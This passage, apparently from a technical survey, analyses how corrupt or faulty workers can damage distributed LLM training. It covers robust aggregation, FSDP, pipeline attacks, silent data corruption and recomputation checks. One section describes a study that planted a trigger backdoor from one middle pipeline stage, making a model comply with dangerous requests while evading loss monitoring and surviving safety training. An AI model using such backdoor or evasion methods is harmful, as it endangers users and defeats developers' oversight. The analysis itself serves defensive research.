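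The single peer that combines each part could also lie about the result. It therefore has to publish a hash of $x$, which fixes its answer, before the group draws a random vector $z$. Every peer then broadcasts the inner product of $z$ with its own clipped difference, and these numbers must add up to zero. With $n$ peers and a gradient of length $d$, each peer transfers on the order of $d + n^2$ values, against $d$ for an efficient all-reduce. The $n^2$ term is negligible for a shard with billions of parameters and 128 peers. None of this requires the vectors to be gradients of a complete model, so in this respect the protocol extends to shards.

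Clipping only limits the damage of one step, but an attacker can attack again at every step. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore have randomly chosen validators recompute other peers' gradients. If a validator reports a discrepancy, all the other peers repeat the calculation and ban either the accused or the accuser. This works because every peer holds the full model and has access to the training data. They used the protocol to pretrain ALBERT-large while almost half of the peers were malicious. That language model is small enough for every peer to hold.

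A validator that holds one shard of Llama 3 405B cannot do the same, because the shard's gradient depends on activations from other workers, and producing those from the training data takes a complete replica of 128 GPUs. The check could also lead peers to ban an honest worker, since a gradient calculated correctly from a false activation would not match the recomputed one. Long's remark is correct about this part of the protocol.

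Later work from Long's company, Pluralis Research, treats robust aggregation as a complement to checks between pipeline stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues, including Long, tested the two together with eight copies of each stage, three of them malicious. Krum's guarantee covers at most two malicious copies out of eight.

### Honest peers send different gradients

Data-parallel peers have the same weights but process different data. Each Llama 3 replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or about 131,000 tokens of a 16-million-token batch. Because their data differ, two honest peers never send quite the same gradient, and an attacker can hide a change smaller than the normal variation between peers.

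Comparing more replicas does not automatically help. When Meta doubled the number of replicas from 64 to 128, it halved the sequences per replica from 32 to 16 to keep the total batch constant. This gives twice as many gradients to compare, but sampling noise makes each one about 1.4 times as uncertain.

Krum's noise condition shows how much this can matter. The larger its factor $\eta$, the closer honest gradients must lie to the true one:

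$$\eta^2 = 2\left(n + f^2 + \frac{f^2(f+2)}{m}\right), \qquad m = n - 2f - 2$$

With 6 peers, one of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 4.1. With 128 peers, it is about 16 for one Byzantine worker and about 504 for the maximum of 62. Sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of tokens, so tolerating 62 Byzantine workers instead of one would take almost a thousand times as much data per replica to keep the same margin. The guarantee against 62 is therefore of little practical use. Krum may well do better than this, since the condition comes from the proof and not from measuring where Krum fails. The group of 6 has a milder noise requirement but no guarantee against a second Byzantine worker.

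### One corrupt machine spoils a whole replica

Robust aggregation rules depend on how many gradients are Byzantine, and in a split model one Byzantine machine can produce many of them. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that a false activation affects the forward pass of every later layer and the backward pass of all layers. A false activation gradient does less damage because it affects only earlier layers.

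In the Llama 3 405B training run, a single GPU that sends a false activation can spoil the parameter gradients of all 128 workers in its replica, even though the other 127 followed the protocol. Each of these workers belongs to a different peer group, so every peer group then contains one bad gradient.

An attacker who controls one GPU in each of 64 replicas has 0.39% of the 16,384 GPUs. Every peer group then contains 64 corrupted gradients out of 128, so no shard has an honest majority. If errors stayed on the GPU where they occurred, the attacker would need 64 GPUs for each of the 128 shards, or 8,192 in total. In the long-sequence configuration, which has eight replicas, four GPUs are enough.

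Attackers may not be able to choose where their machines are placed. If the 64 GPUs were placed at random, some would share a replica, so the 64 would spoil about 50 of the 128 replicas on average. Spoiling half would take roughly 90 randomly placed GPUs, only 0.55% of the total.

A calculation that ignores the spread of errors gives a far more comfortable answer. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a bound for $b$ malicious workers assigned at random to $p$ pipeline stages with $d$ workers each. Every stage keeps an honest majority with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ if

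$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

The proof depends only on how malicious workers are distributed among peer groups, so it applies equally to Llama 3's 128 groups of 128 workers. For a probability of 99%, it allows about 5,000 malicious GPUs, or 31% of the run. The gap between 5,000 and 90 exists entirely because errors spread within a replica. The bound suits Dolatabadi and colleagues' proposed system, where trusted nodes inspect the values between stages and are meant to stop a false activation before it spreads.

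These counts show when a guarantee lapses, but an attack may still fail after that point. An attacker who falsifies an activation does not directly choose the gradients that honest workers then compute, and may struggle to push them all in one useful direction. A theorem about Byzantine workers must still count these gradients as arbitrary, because they no longer estimate the true gradient.

The numbers are much more favourable for accidental faults. Wang cites production experience in which a 9,600-GPU job typically has one or two faulty servers. With eight-way tensor parallelism, a server of eight GPUs usually belongs to a single replica, so two faulty servers would spoil at most two replicas. That is a small minority of 128 replicas, but two of Megatron 1T's six would be more than Krum's guarantee permits, though the other four would still be a majority.

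*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training over the internet that has no fixed replicas. Pluralis Research used it for a model with 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages. Each small batch of data takes its own route through one worker per stage, so a corrupt worker is paired with many different workers instead of repeatedly spoiling the same replica. Suppose that 5% of the workers in one stage are corrupt, routes are random, and an honest worker in another stage processes 20 small batches before it updates its weights. The chance that none of the 20 has passed through a corrupt worker is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so most honest workers would make an update that is partly wrong. In *Agora*, workers apply their updates independently and only occasionally average part of their weights, so the error is already in the weights when they exchange them.

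### Sums come before inspection

Even with enough honest peers, a standard training run gives workers no separate gradients to compare, because the all-reduce delivers only their sum. To use a robust rule, engineers would have to replace the all-reduce with an exchange that delivers every contribution separately, as Gorbunov and colleagues do. The worker combining each part of the gradient would then have to hold every peer's version of that part in memory at once. If 128 peers split a shard's gradient into 128 parts, the versions of one part take up as much memory as the whole shard's gradient, unless the workers process the part in smaller blocks.

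Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) removes another comparison. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 128 replicas of Llama 3 405B divided the gradients and optimizer state among themselves. For each shard of about 3.2 billion parameters, each replica's GPU kept the portion for about 25 million. After the backward pass, a reduce-scatter gave each GPU the summed gradient for its own 25 million parameters. The GPU updated those parameters and sent the new values to the others.

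In plain data parallelism, all 128 peers would have performed the same update on the same numbers, so their results would have to match and a peer that made a mistake in the update would stand out. Under FSDP, only one of the 16,384 GPUs holds the optimizer state for a given parameter, so no other GPU can repeat the update. FSDP saves memory by giving up these copies. Avraham and colleagues write that the purpose of FSDP and the related method ZeRO is to "remove redundancy".

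Wang's fault-finding system skips its comparison of stored shards under pure FSDP because no two workers own the same shard. It also turns off its optimizer check wherever an update has a single owner. Both comparisons remain possible in principle with a hybrid arrangement that divides the state within a group of workers and keeps further copies in other groups, but this uses more memory.

A malicious GPU that is the single owner of 25 million parameters can compute its gradients honestly, receive the correct sum for those parameters, and then send false new weights to all 128 replicas. Robust aggregation does not help, because the attack comes after the gradients have been combined. The other peers could check that the weights have not changed by an implausible amount, but they lack the data to calculate the correct values.

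FSDP leaves the peers' gradients as comparable as before, because every worker still computes on its own data and briefly has its own gradient for the whole shard. A robust rule would have to act on these gradients before the reduce-scatter.

### Exact copies have to be created

The claim that split models leave nothing to compare is therefore true only within one replica. Gradients from different replicas can be compared statistically, provided that corrupt machines have affected fewer than half of the replicas and that someone checks the gradients before summing them. Ordinary training does not produce gradients that must match exactly, whether or not the model is split. To get them, engineers have to make two workers process the same data with the same weights.

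*SPARe* (2026), a method for keeping very large runs going when machines fail, assigns work in a way that would allow this. In one example, nine groups of machines train on nine portions of data, and each group is assigned three portions in a rotating order. While all the groups are running, each computes only the first portion on its list, and together they cover all nine. If a group drops out, another group that has the same portion further down its own list computes it instead.

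The scheme protects against machines that stop, but not against machines that send false gradients. While nothing fails, no group starts on its second portion, so each gradient is computed only once. To produce two versions of each gradient for comparison, every group would have to compute a second portion at every step, which would roughly double the computation in the forward and backward passes.

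## How much harm can one corrupt machine do?

In a standard training run, nobody checks what a worker sends to the rest of its replica, so a false value goes straight into the next computation. This can stop the model from learning anything, while subtler corruption can produce a model that passes its usual tests but behaves as an attacker intended. Researchers have tested deliberate attacks mainly on pipeline parallelism, and the direct evidence for tensor parallelism comes from defective hardware.

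### Wrecking a single pipeline

Lu and colleagues tried two attacks that require almost no skill. In the *forward attack*, a malicious stage computes its activation correctly but flips the sign of every number before sending it on. In the *backward attack*, the stage replaces the activation gradient with random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

They fine-tuned existing language models, splitting each one across six machines. The attacker could take over one stage at a time, but never the first or the last. An earlier version of the work, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), defines the *attack rate* as the share of training iterations that the attacker corrupts, so a rate of 0.3 leaves seven iterations in ten uncorrupted.

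The table gives each model's *perplexity*, the exponential of its average loss per token. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 0.3 | Forward, 0.7 | Backward, 0.3 | Backward, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, WikiText-2 | 29.77 | 24.82 | 52.37 | 27.73 | 2,128.31 |
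| OPT-350M, paper abstracts | 22.61 | 20.90 | 1,383.81 | 56.14 | 1,384.22 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41.38 | 38.30 | 3,578.41 | 355.31 | 3,584.42 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, WikiText-2 | 40.05 | 56.43 | 2,503.65 | 25.45 | 788.40 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, paper abstracts | 35.34 | 28.89 | 843.38 | 23.42 | 275.40 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, OpenWebText | 53.41 | 988.80 | 3,226.01 | 104.87 | 2,064.69 |

At the higher rate, all twelve attacked models got worse, eleven of them by a factor of 8 to 87. Lu and colleagues report increases above 200-fold, but their table does not support that figure. The models were competent before the attack and lost most of their ability because of it.

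The results at the lower rate are erratic. The forward attack multiplied GPT-2's perplexity on OpenWebText by almost 19, yet seven of the twelve attacked models scored better than the unattacked ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that the unattacked models had overfitted, learning the peculiarities of the training text over many iterations and handling new text less well as a result. The overfitting might have been severe because, as the 2023 version adds, they had switched off dropout, which normally counteracts it. Their defence needs a duplicate of each stage to give exactly the same results as the original. On this account, the occasional corruption partly made up for the missing dropout by reducing overfitting in the attacked models.

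The overfitting explanation is plausible, because models trained with the defence, which bypasses suspect stages, also beat the unattacked ones, in one case with a third of the perplexity. But Lu and colleagues did not test it by running the comparison with dropout on. Overfitting cannot explain a twentyfold increase, but the smaller differences in the table mean little until someone runs that comparison, because the baseline was not a well-trained model.

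### Attackers in a run with eight copies

Lu and colleagues attacked a single pipeline, which has no honest replicas to dilute the damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues instead attacked a run with eight copies of every stage. They trained a Llama-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch, with each of its 16 layers on a separate stage, using 128 workers in all. Two of the eight workers in each stage were malicious, except in the protected first and last stages, and a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. The attacks began after 1,000 honest steps, and training stopped at step 5,000.

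Their paper is about a monitoring system, SENTINEL, but they also ran every attack without it. The table shows the validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, for some of these undefended runs.

| What the attackers sent | Attack on activations | Attack on activation gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values (no attack) | 3.821 | 3.821 |
| Zeros | 11.761 | 3.942 |
| Ones | 7.778 | 10.630 |
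| Random numbers | 7.778 | 9.595 |
| Correct values, all signs flipped | 4.109 | 3.893 |
| Correct values, 1% of signs flipped | 4.670 | 3.982 |
| Correct values plus noise | 3.892 | 10.813 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.675 | 10.157 |
| Noise made to resemble normal values | 7.682 | 4.176 |

The contrast between the two columns is clearest when the attackers send zeros. Llama's layers have no constant terms, so a layer that receives zeros outputs zeros, and so does every layer after it. The last layer then gives every token the same score. A model that gives equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary has a loss of about 11.76 on any text, and Dolatabadi and colleagues measured 11.761 on all three of their datasets. If the attackers were still sending zeros during the measurement, part of this loss comes from the ongoing attack rather than lasting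 damage to the weights.

A zeroed activation gradient does much less harm. The earlier stages of that replica receive no correction from that batch, rather than a false one. When the peers average their parameter gradients, the honest peers still determine the direction of the update, and the zeros only make it smaller.

False activations also reach further, because they corrupt both the forward and the backward pass, and the error can grow along the way. If $J_s$ is the matrix of derivatives of stage $s$'s output with respect to its input, a small change $\delta$ in the activation leaving stage $s$ changes the output of the last stage, $h_p$, by approximately

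$$\Delta h_p \approx J_p\, J_{p-1} \cdots J_{s+1}\, \delta$$

An error from an early stage passes through more of these factors, each of which may enlarge it. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that early stages are typically the most vulnerable. They also note that activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, so an attacker can make larger changes to the activations.

Wider reach does not always mean more harm. Across all twelve attacks, the activation version did more damage in eight, but six of those eight are variants of two methods, partial sign flips and disguised noise. The gradient version did more damage when the attack used ones, random numbers or added noise. The difference in scale probably explains this too, because values around one are ordinary among activations but enormous among gradients. It can't be the whole explanation, since gradients that were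 only 100 steps old should have been of ordinary size, yet they raised the loss to 10.157.

A bigger change does not reliably do more damage. Flipping 1% of the signs in an activation hurt the model more than flipping all of them. Disguised noise, which stays within the normal spread of the values, harmed activations almost as much as openly random numbers did.

These figures do not measure what one machine can do, because about a fifth of the 128 workers were malicious. The attackers were spread over most of the stages, so most replicas would have contained at least one. A single malicious worker would corrupt one of the eight gradients that the peers average for each shard. The other seven would outweigh a corrupted gradient of normal size, but a very large one would dominate the average.

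### Defective servers under tensor parallelism

Under tensor parallelism, the all-reduce spreads a false partial sum to every worker in the group. Hardware faults cause such errors in practice. Ma and colleagues cite Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google, which estimated one such event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

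"Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training" paired 15 defective servers with healthy ones and examined the errors at three levels. Within single attention and feed-forward blocks, wrong values were rare on most servers but could be far off. In the worst step on one server, the wrong values in the forward pass of attention were off by an average of 1,120 times the correct value. The errors also came in bursts. Some servers had none in most steps, and on the two worst, errors peaked in the first few steps, when starting the run probably put the most load on the machine.

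For the second level, Ma and colleagues let errors accumulate through a complete training step and compared the resulting parameter gradients. They then copied the healthy server's weights to the defective one, so that both started the next step from the same point. If $g'_j$ is the defective server's gradient at step $j$ and $g_j$ the correct one, the worst error on a server is

$$\max_j \frac{\lVert g'_j - g_j \rVert}{\lVert g_j \rVert}$$

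The highest value was 5.1%, and eight of the 15 servers stayed below 1%. Gradients from honest data-parallel workers would usually differ by more than this, so a robust aggregation rule that compared gradients across replicas would be unlikely to detect the corruption.

At the third level, the servers trained without any correction. In pretraining, the defective servers' loss curves were nearly identical to the healthy server's, but their weights drifted steadily from the correct ones. One server made no errors until step 450, and then its weights began to diverge about as fast as the others'. How fast a server's weights diverged had little to do with how frequent or severe its errors were. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only shifts training slightly onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then makes the paths diverge.

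Training that follows a different path doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. When the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing model, on multiple-choice questions, most of the defective servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the affected models typically gave different answers from the healthy server's model on about 5% of the questions. Changing the order of the training data on a healthy server changed 6.7% of the answers.

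The one severe failure came during fine-tuning on CosmosQA, when the loss suddenly jumped on three servers. On two of them, the jump came midway and training recovered, with final accuracies of 90.3%, compared with 90.8% on the healthy server. On the third, server 6, the jump came near the end, and the resulting model answered no questions correctly. The original model had scored 56% before fine-tuning.

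Server 6 did not stand out in the earlier measurements. Its worst gradient error was 0.4%, and fewer than one in a hundred million of its values were wrong in the block-level test. Server 11, which had the largest gradient error, produced a model with 90.6% accuracy. The average size of a machine's errors was therefore a poor predictor of the harm it could do.

Ma and colleagues ran each model entirely on one defective server. In a large run, gradients from healthy replicas would dilute the errors, but the combined update would also spread them to every replica. The experiments were short compared with a real pretraining run, and the constant comparisons may have made errors rarer by reducing the load on the chips. One server produced errors at every step in the second experiment but only occasionally in the first.

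### Faults planted in the arithmetic

Defective servers are rare, and nobody can choose when they fail. For *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) therefore created faults on a healthy GPU. Their software flips one bit of a number as it enters a matrix multiplication and restores the bit afterwards, so that only the result of the multiplication is wrong. They trained Llama-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each run used a single GPU, so the study covers how a fault starts on one worker but not how it spreads to others.

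The effect of a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. The number format, bfloat16, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. In the 60-million-parameter model, only flips in the exponent measurably changed the loss. A flip in the middle of the exponent can multiply a number by 256 or 65,536. Flips in the exponent's highest bits produced NaN ("not a number"), which then spread through the calculation.

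Faults in the backward pass did far more damage than faults in the forward pass. The *gradient norm*, the length of the gradient vector, normally stayed near 2. Backward-pass faults pushed it to between 100 and $10^{19}$, and sometimes to infinity, while forward-pass faults never produced such a jump. These results are compatible with the idea that false activations reach further, because the two experiments corrupt different things. An attacker who zeroes an activation replaces everything the next stage receives, whereas a flipped bit corrupts only a few of many products. In the backward pass, a few huge numbers are enough to do serious damage because they go directly into the update. This fits Dolatabadi and colleagues' results, in which the gradient attacks that introduced large numbers were among the most destructive.

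Most developers guard against oversized gradients by *clipping*. If the norm exceeds a threshold $\tau$, they shrink the whole gradient to that length:

$$\tilde g = g \cdot \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert g \rVert}\right\}$$

Gradient clipping kept training going after most faults. Without it, one corrupted gradient could stop training permanently, because the optimizer divides each update by a running measure of past gradient sizes. Once that measure becomes infinite, the updates are zero.

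But if the gradient's norm is infinite, the clipping factor $\tau / \lVert g \rVert$ is zero, and clipping sets the entire gradient to zero. The optimizer then moves the weights only by the momentum left over from earlier steps. In a data-parallel run, the infinite value would enter the sum of all the replicas' gradients, so a single worker could cancel a step's work on thousands of GPUs. Altenbernd and colleagues raise this possibility without testing it, but it follows from the formula. A worker that did this at every step would stop all learning, though engineers would almost certainly notice.

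The damage depended strongly on how often faults occurred. For one sensitive operation, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with one in ten steps and 4.33 with one in a hundred. With one in a thousand it was 4.30, the same as without faults. Longer runs of 10,000 steps, with a fault roughly every 100 steps lasting for one to five steps, gave these losses:

| Model size | No faults | With faults | With faults, suspicious steps repeated |
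|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The seemingly small increases set the models back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Altenbernd and colleagues describe the runs as stress tests because they chose the most damaging operations and a much higher fault rate than real clusters experience.

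The last column shows the effect of a simple remedy. The training program repeats a step if the size of the weight updates changes suddenly, and it treats the change as more significant if the gradient norm has also jumped. This restored the normal loss and slowed training by about 1%. The remedy relies on the fault not recurring in the same way during the repeat, and in the experiment the faults were switched off for the repeated step.

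### From accidents to attacks

An attacker can send any value that a broken chip can, so if a server with an error rate below one in a hundred million can ruin a fine-tuned model by accident, a malicious server can do at least as much harm. Such accidents also show that wrong values in a tensor-parallel group can go unnoticed for a long time, because the loss may look normal throughout.

They do not set an upper limit on the harm. Suppose each step adds an error 5% as long as the true gradient, whose length stays constant. If the errors point in independent random directions, they largely cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps it is typically about 5 gradient lengths. An attacker who always pushed in the same direction would accumulate an error of 500 gradient lengths. The attacker could also choose when to act, for example just before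 the end of fine-tuning, when server 6 happened to fail.

Remedies for accidental faults do not necessarily work against a malicious worker. If the program repeats a step, an intermittent fault will probably give a different result, but a malicious worker can return the same false result both times. It can also keep its changes too small to trigger a check for sudden jumps.

None of these hardware studies put a deliberate attacker inside a tensor-parallel group. Such an attacker would certainly be able to alter the whole group's activations, because they are computed by adding partial sums from each member. No one has tested how precisely the attacker could steer the finished model this way.

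### A hidden behaviour from one stage

Engineers can detect an attack that raises the loss, stop the run, and return to an earlier copy of the weights. They mainly lose time, even if they cannot tell which machine was responsible. A *backdoor* is harder to deal with because the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger, and then does what the attacker wants.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a single pipeline stage can plant a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, which already follows instructions and refuses many dangerous requests, on conversations about finance. They divided the model into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second, which sees neither the model's input text nor its output text. The attacker used its own copy of the public starting model to work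 out a change to its stage's weights in advance, then introduced that change during training.

Ersoy and colleagues wanted the model to comply with dangerous requests whenever the trigger was present. Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified each reply as safe or unsafe. The trigger cut the share of safe replies from 80% to 6%. Only 80% were safe without the trigger because fine-tuning on harmless finance data had already weakened the model's refusals somewhat. The researchers then gave the model further safety training, as a cautious developer might, and the backdoor still worked on about 60% of the dangerous prompts.

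Someone who holds only a middle section of a pipeline can still control the model's behaviour, because the other stages adapt to whatever that section sends, or at least pass it on. Changing a quarter of the layers was enough to do this. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a blog post from the company where some of the researchers work, explains that people may have underestimated this risk because no participant sees the whole model, which can make such control seem impossible.

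The validation loss hardly moved during the attack. This is what one would expect, because the loss is an average over examples that do not contain the trigger. If a fraction $q$ of the validation examples did contain it, the loss would be

$$L_{\text{val}} = (1 - q)\, L_{\text{normal}} + q\, L_{\text{trigger}}$$

When $q = 0$, the second term is zero, however badly the model behaves when triggered. Even if one example in 100,000 contained the trigger and its loss were higher by 5, the average would rise by only 0.00005, which is less than the 0.002 difference between Dolatabadi and colleagues' two unattacked runs, one with their monitors and one without. A developer who does not know the trigger would have to find it by luck, and Gensyn says this ignorance is why safety training may fail to remove the backdoor.

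Monitoring the loss can catch some backdoors. A cruder version of the attack caused a large spike in validation loss at the start of training, and later safety training erased the backdoor. A normal loss curve rules out crude attacks like this, but it is almost no evidence against a careful one. Ma and colleagues' servers had already produced different weights with the same loss, even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

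The experiment tested only one small model, one fine-tuning task and an attacker who held a quarter of the layers. A single GPU in the Llama 3 405B run held 1/128 of a replica, and nobody has shown that a similar backdoor would fit into so small a part. The experiment also had only one worker per stage. In a run with several replicas, honest peers would hold the same shard, and comparing weights could expose the change. That comparison would not be possible if the run used fully sharded data parallelism and the attacker was the only owner of the weights in question.

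The attacker also had to know the starting weights. Ersoy and colleagues argue that this is realistic for decentralized post-training, because it is hard to hide a model from participants who hold parts of it, and such projects build on public models anyway. The argument does not apply to pretraining from scratch, where the weights start out random and there is no finished model on which to prepare the change. The attacker must also either know which layers it will receive or prepare a separate change for every possible stage.

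## Can neighbouring stages check each other by repeating the work?

The neighbours of a pipeline stage have all its inputs and outputs but not its weights, so they cannot check its results. Lu and colleagues propose that each stage store a copy of the preceding stage's layers and repeat that stage's calculation before using the result.

### Copies made for crashes

The idea builds on *Bamboo* (Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a system for training models on spare cloud machines. These cost about 30% of the normal price, but the provider can take them back at any time. Each machine in the pipeline holds its own layers and a copy of the next machine's layers, and runs the forward pass through both. If the next machine is lost, the one before it already has the weights and intermediate results it needs to take over.

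This placement reduces network traffic because a machine's own output is also the input to the layers it has copied. Much of the extra forward work fits into "bubbles", the idle periods when a stage waits for its neighbours. Bamboo repeats the backward pass only after a machine is lost.

Bamboo detects a crash from the broken connection, so it doesn't need to compare the two sets of results. It would not detect a machine that stayed connected and sent false values.

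### Turning the copy into a check

Lu and colleagues reverse Bamboo's placement, so that each stage also holds the layers of the stage before it. Each stage sends its successor both its output and the input it used, so the successor can repeat the computation and check the output before using it.

Take a pipeline of four stages in which each of the first three multiplies its input by a single weight. The weights are 2, 3 and 4, and the last stage computes the loss. With an input of 1, the correct activations are 2, 6 and 24. Suppose an attacker at stage 2 flips the sign of its output:

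1. Stage 1 sends 2 to stage 2.
2. Stage 2 sends the pair (2, −6) to stage 3.
3. Stage 3 multiplies 2 by its copy of stage 2's weight and gets 6. This differs from −6, so stage 3 raises an alarm.
4. Stage 4 receives nothing until the training program has dealt with the alarm.

A cleverer attacker would look for an input that does produce −6 and send the pair (−2, −6), so that the recalculation matches. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues add a "jumping connection" that also sends each stage's output directly to the stage two places ahead. Stage 3 has therefore received the value 2 from stage 1, and can detect that −2 is not the input stage 2 was given.

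In general, stage 3 receives a pair $(u, v)$ from stage 2 and the activation $h_1$ from stage 1. It continues only if

$$u = h_1 \quad\text{and}\quad v = f_2(u;\,\theta_2)$$

where $f_2$ is the calculation of stage 2 and $\theta_2$ its weights. Together, the two conditions give $v = f_2(h_1; \theta_2)$, which is the correct output. A false output therefore always fails at least one of them.

### From three suspects to two

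An alarm shows that something is wrong but not which stage is responsible. If stage 5 of a longer pipeline raises an alarm, an attacker at stage 5 may have invented the error, or one at stage 4 may have sent a false pair. An attacker at stage 3 could also have sent the correct activation to stage 4 and a different one directly to stage 5, which would make stage 4 appear responsible.

Lu and colleagues rule out stage 3 by adding a central server, which they assume nobody can attack. Each stage sends its output to the server once, and the server forwards it to the next two stages. Stage 3 can no longer send different values to stages 4 and 5, so only those two remain under suspicion. To decide between them, a trusted machine would have to repeat stage 4's calculation, which requires stage 4's weights.

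Restarting the iteration after an alarm would waste the work already done, so Lu and colleagues skip both stages that might be faulty. The server sends stage 3's output straight to stage 6. The idea comes from *stochastic depth*, a training technique that randomly leaves out layers. Skipping stages works in a transformer because every layer's output has the same shape as its input.

Skipping also restricts which weights can change. Stage 4 holds the copy of stage 3's layers, and that copy receives no update while the server bypasses stage 4. Stage 3 must therefore leave its own weights unchanged too, or the two would no longer match. For the same reason, stage 6 must not update its copy of stage 5's layers. One false value therefore prevents updates to three stages' layers in that iteration, which is half the stages in the six-stage pipelines used in the experiments.

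This is tolerable if the attacker strikes at different stages from one iteration to the next, as Lu and colleagues allow. But an attacker who stayed at one stage and caused an alarm in every iteration could keep the same three stages frozen for the whole run, even if the alarms were false. In fine-tuning, the frozen layers would keep their useful starting weights, but in pretraining their weights would stay random. To prevent this, the owner of the run would have to replace both suspects, even though one of them is honest.

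### Results against attack and restart

Lu and colleagues tested the complete defence against the sign-flipping attack on activations. According to the 2023 version of their paper, the attacker corrupted half of the iterations. The table gives the fine-tuned models' perplexity (lower is better).

| Model and text | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, paper abstracts | 22.61 | 601.92 | 19.31 |
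| BLOOM-560M, paper abstracts | 67.15 | 1,682.94 | 22.54 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, paper abstracts | 35.34 | 185.11 | 19.12 |
| BLOOM-7B, paper abstracts | 59.06 | 818.43 | 27.91 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41.38 | 3,563.56 | 34.85 |
| BLOOM-560M, OpenWebText | 122.25 | 3,984.84 | 61.65 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, OpenWebText | 53.41 | 2,435.17 | 36.56 |
| BLOOM-7B, OpenWebText | 102.94 | 3,077.24 | 52.62 |

The defence reduced perplexity by a factor of 10 to 102. All eight defended models also did better than the unattacked models. Lu and colleagues credit the skipping for this. They suspect that the unattacked models overfit, and believe that skipping acts as *regularization*, which limits overfitting.

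Another possible explanation is that the defended models had less opportunity to overfit, since half of their layers skipped their updates in every attacked iteration. A run with random skipping but no attacker, or an unattacked run that stopped earlier, would help distinguish the two explanations. Without such a run, the table is good evidence that the defence blocks a crude attack, but it cannot show whether skipping harms a well-trained model.

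Lu and colleagues also compared skipping with restarting, using GPT-2 1.5B and OPT-350M on two datasets. At most points in training, skipping gave the lower training loss, as expected, since the models still learned something from attacked iterations that a restart would have discarded. They counted iterations rather than hours, so the comparison doesn't show how much time skipping saves.

### What "100% detection" depends on

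Lu and colleagues say their method detects malicious behaviour with 100% accuracy. They did not measure this separately, because they consider it "logically proven". The logic is sound for a single attacker in the forward pass if the copied weights and the arithmetic match exactly.

This method fails if two neighbouring stages collude. Suppose attackers control stages 2 and 3 in the four-stage example. Stage 3 accepts the false −6 without raising an alarm, multiplies it by 4, and sends (−6, −24) to stage 4. Stage 4's copy of stage 3 also gives −24, and the −6 matches the value stage 2 sends directly to stage 4, so both checks pass.

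Lu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an attacker can compromise only one stage at a time. That is a strong assumption in an open network. If each of the 14 middle stages of a 16-stage pipeline had a 25% chance of being malicious, about half of such pipelines would contain two malicious neighbours.

Bamboo has a similar weakness, since it cannot recover if two neighbouring machines are lost at the same time. Thorpe and colleagues found that machines lost together were usually in the same data-centre zone, so they put neighbours in different zones. A training network could give neighbouring stages to unrelated contributors, but an attacker who joined under several names could still end up with neighbouring stages.

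The first and last stages need separate protection. No stage comes after the last one to check its output, and checking the first would require access to the training data. The design therefore depends on the data's owner running both. In the experiments, the owner supplies two of the six machines, as well as the central server, which receives every activation once and sends it out twice.

The backward check is less clearly worked out. Lu and colleagues say it mirrors the forward check, but an exact mirror would require each stage to hold a copy of the *next* stage's layers as well, making three sets in all. Alternatively, stage 3 could use its existing copy of stage 2 to check the activation gradient that stage 2 sends to stage 1, but stage 1 would then have to wait for stage 3 to finish before it could safely use that gradient.

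### When honest machines disagree

Exact comparison also works only if two honest machines get exactly the same answer. Computers round after every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and different types of GPU add numbers in different orders. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of the same seven matrix multiplications on three types of NVIDIA GPU. With the standard software library, none of the seven gave identical results on all three. Where results from two GPUs differed, 88–99% of the output values were different, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.

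Lu and colleagues used four types of GPU in their experiments. A strict equality test between different types would probably have raised an alarm on almost every batch, even without an attacker. They report neither a tolerance for small differences nor a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how their system handled these differences.

One remedy is to make every GPU add numbers in the same order. Cooper and colleagues obtained identical results in all seven cases using software that does this, though they studied inference rather than training. *Verde* (2025) describes a similar library that supports training, with an overhead of around 60% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

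*TAO* (2025) instead accepts any result within an error bound calculated for each type of operation. This lets machines keep their fastest software, but an attacker can shift values freely within the bound. Detection would be certain only for false values whose error exceeds the bound.

If two stages each updated their own copy of a layer, rounding would also make the copied weights slowly diverge. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that models trained on different GPU types ended up with different weights, even with the same software, random seed and data order.

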